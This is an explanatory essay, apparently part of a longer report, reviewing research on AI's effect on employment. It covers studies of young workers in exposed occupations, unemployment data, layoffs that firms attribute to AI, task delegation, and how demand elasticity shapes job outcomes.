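Comparing occupations doesn't show whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) can test this directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and compared changes among people who used AI chatbots with those among similar people who didn't.

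Research in Denmark found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed workers, including young ones, at about the same rates as other workplaces. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but firms that adopted AI did not account for the decline.

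Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. AI users were also more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers did. They were too few to affect the average.

This is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots had already replaced junior staff at the firms using them. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the data end before AI agents could carry out long tasks. The comparison could also miss effects on firms without AI, which might lose business to firms that have it or stop hiring while they wait to see what AI can do.

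An American study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum reached a different result. Using résumés and job advertisements, they found that firms adopting AI hired fewer junior workers. They identified those firms from advertisements for workers with generative AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements reliably show who uses the tools.

### Unemployment and total employment

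Studies of workers of all ages mostly find little substitution. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report for Anthropic, uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose jobs have no measured exposure. Since late 2022, unemployment has changed by about the same amount in both groups. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting work in exposed occupations fell by 14% compared with 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but other researchers using the same survey also find similar changes in unemployment across exposure levels. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) estimates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth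 of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations, which should shift away from vulnerable jobs if AI is automating them at scale. Its first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An update on October 14, 2026 still found no clear effect on employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)).

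The newest figures cover June to August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with either group. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

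Programmers are an exception. *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper (Crane and Soto, 2026), estimates how many programmers there would be if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. If an industry grows by 5%, for instance, its number of programmers should also grow by 5%. Any shortfall must come from something specific to programmers. Programmer employment is still growing, but after this adjustment, its growth has been about three percentage points a year slower since ChatGPT's release than before.

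A large employment gap for young workers can leave total employment almost unchanged. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even the full 19% shortfall therefore amounts to about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure exposure. One common measure counts a task as exposed if a language model could make it at least twice as fast, which covers 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory count only tasks for which people already use Claude at work, and give more weight to automation, which lowers the figure to 33%. Crane and Soto found that two widely used measures differ considerably, although both rank programming near the top.

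Researchers also measure different outcomes. A graduate who can't find a first job may stay in education or work in a café, and wouldn't count as unemployed in either case, so hiring could fall sharply without raising unemployment. ADP's payroll data include enough people to detect such a fall, but they cover only the company's customers. The Current Population Survey covers the whole country, but its much smaller sample makes narrow age groups hard to study, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out.

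The size of the employment gap depends heavily on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, the gap was only two points, which could be due to chance. The results are very similar for professional, information and financial firms, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Some young people may have found office jobs in hospitals and schools instead of banks.

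Even where the gap is real, AI may not be the cause. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms usually hire less when borrowing is expensive. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began before ChatGPT. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then had too many staff. Remote work may make it harder to train beginners. American firms of all kinds are also hiring little, which hurts people who don't yet have a job, as EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues.

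Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, after allowing for each rival cause.

| Rival cause allowed for | Gap | 95% statistical range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
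| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the decline by this test, although Tucker attributes up to a quarter of it to them. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference. Controlling for education halves the gap, but the interpretation is unclear. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

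Pandemic overhiring explains some of the fall. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise, but employment kept falling for more than three years after it had done so.

AI probably caused part of the remaining decline, because the decline is steepest where people use AI to automate work, and interest rates or poor schooling wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the 19% shortfall doesn't measure AI's effect on young Americans in general.

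### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements are a poor guide to how many people AI has replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, examined several well-known cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block said it would cut 4,000 jobs because AI allowed smaller teams, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive denied that AI was the cause.

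In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was better received than citing financial problems.

Some firms also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% reported large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported them after putting it to use. The first group made these cuts before AI was doing the work, and they may have to hire again if it falls short of their expectations.

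Companies have attributed very few layoffs to AI in official notices. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This is probably an undercount, since companies gain little by saying yes and the form doesn't cover jobs they left unfilled because of AI.

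A survey of workers gives a higher estimate of job losses to AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement (SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026)). The 3% represents fewer than 40 people, and employees often don't know why their employer let them go.

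AI can also eliminate jobs by drawing customers away from a company's product, without doing the employees' work. Chegg, which sold homework help, laid off staff after students turned to chatbots. Telegraph operators lost their jobs in a similar way when people bought telephones.

### Replacing tasks without reducing employment

AI is already taking over some tasks from people. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026, using a randomly recruited panel. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, at 7.1% of respondents.

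The amount of work may be small, even though one in five is a large share of workers. If each of them had handed over two hours a week, that would average 0.4 hours per American worker, or 1% of a 40-hour week. The coworker may also have moved on to something else. And about one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before.

Freelancers have less protection than employees because a client can stop ordering from them. In a 2024 study of a large online marketplace, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found a modest early decline in work for freelancers in occupations exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, these freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs per month and earned about 5% less.

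Even when AI reduces the labour needed for each product, employment can grow if customers buy enough more of it. Suppose a firm sells 100 websites a year at $10,000 each, and each takes 100 hours of work. AI cuts that to 60 hours, and competition brings the price down to $6,000. The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price:

new hours = old hours × (old price / new price)^(elasticity − 1)

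| Elasticity of demand | Websites sold | Hours of human work | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 7,750 | −23% |
| 1 | 167 | 10,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 215 | 12,900 | +29% |

Narayanan and Kapoor think software is like the last row. Farm machinery eliminated most farm jobs because people eat roughly the same amount however cheap food becomes. But software has been getting cheaper for decades, and the number of programmers has grown. Crane and Soto think strong demand growth is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Evidence from app marketplaces, where new apps multiplied but their total use didn't, suggests that demand hasn't caught up yet.

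This protection depends on people still doing part of the work. If AI could build the whole website, the firm could meet any extra demand with more AI.

### What the data can say about speed

Rapid replacement of workers would be easy to see in the unemployment rate. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth of jobs were laid off, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. In May 2025, Dario Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The rate was 4.2% in June 2026, and McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

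Slow replacement could go undetected. Massenkoff and McCrory's method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment rate relative to other workers'. Suppose AI eliminated 3% of the jobs in the most exposed quarter of the workforce each year, and each displaced worker took four months to find another job. Only 1% of that group would be unemployed because of AI at any time, which is at the limit of what the method can detect.

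Three percent of that quarter of the workforce is about 1.2 million jobs a year. By the earlier calculation, AI priced at half the human wage would have to do the work of 40 million people to earn $2 trillion a year. Undetected replacement on this scale would pay for only a small part of the planned data centres. Most of the money would have to come from helping people who keep their jobs, or from work that nobody was paid to do before.

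The gap for young workers hasn't widened faster as AI has improved. It reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, growing by five to six points a year. It then reached 19% by June 2026, growing by four to five points a year, although AI became far more capable over those months. Either firms take years to respond to better AI, or AI's ability isn't the main cause of the gap.

The small employment effects so far could be due to slow adoption, but they could also be due to AI not yet being able to do whole jobs. If a job has 20 essential tasks, a worker may keep it when AI can do 19 of them and lose it soon after AI can do the last. McCrory reports that there is no occupation in which people use Claude for every task.

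Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a threshold. They argue that AI already writes most code without mass layoffs, and that people will still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. This is a good reason not to expect layoffs from better coding alone. But AI that matched a software engineer would also make those decisions and need no more checking than a person does, so we can't tell from today's tools what would happen then. Law and custom might still require a human to take responsibility.

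Combining employment data with tests of whole jobs could help researchers distinguish the two explanations. Occupations with high staff turnover, such as call-centre work, would be the best to study, because firms can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. If AI passed realistic tests of the whole job and call-centre employment still fell by only a few percent a year, slow adoption would be the obstacle. If AI kept failing the tests, researchers could learn little from steady employment about how fast firms could act.

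So far the decline in employment is almost entirely among young workers, which is consistent with AI doing the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners. AI that could do whole jobs would also compete with experienced workers, so their employment in the same occupations should start to fall too, and dismissals should rise.

Researchers could also check how employment in an occupation changes as AI takes over more of its tasks. A steady decline would suggest gradual substitution. If employment instead holds up until AI can do nearly all the tasks and then drops, that would suggest a threshold for substitution.

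Freelance markets should react to AI first, because clients have no staff to dismiss and few systems to rebuild. If freelance translators' earnings collapsed while translation agencies kept their employees, that would probably mean AI can do the work and the agencies are slow to change. If freelance earnings and agency employment both held steady even though clients had tried the best AI, it probably can't do the work yet.
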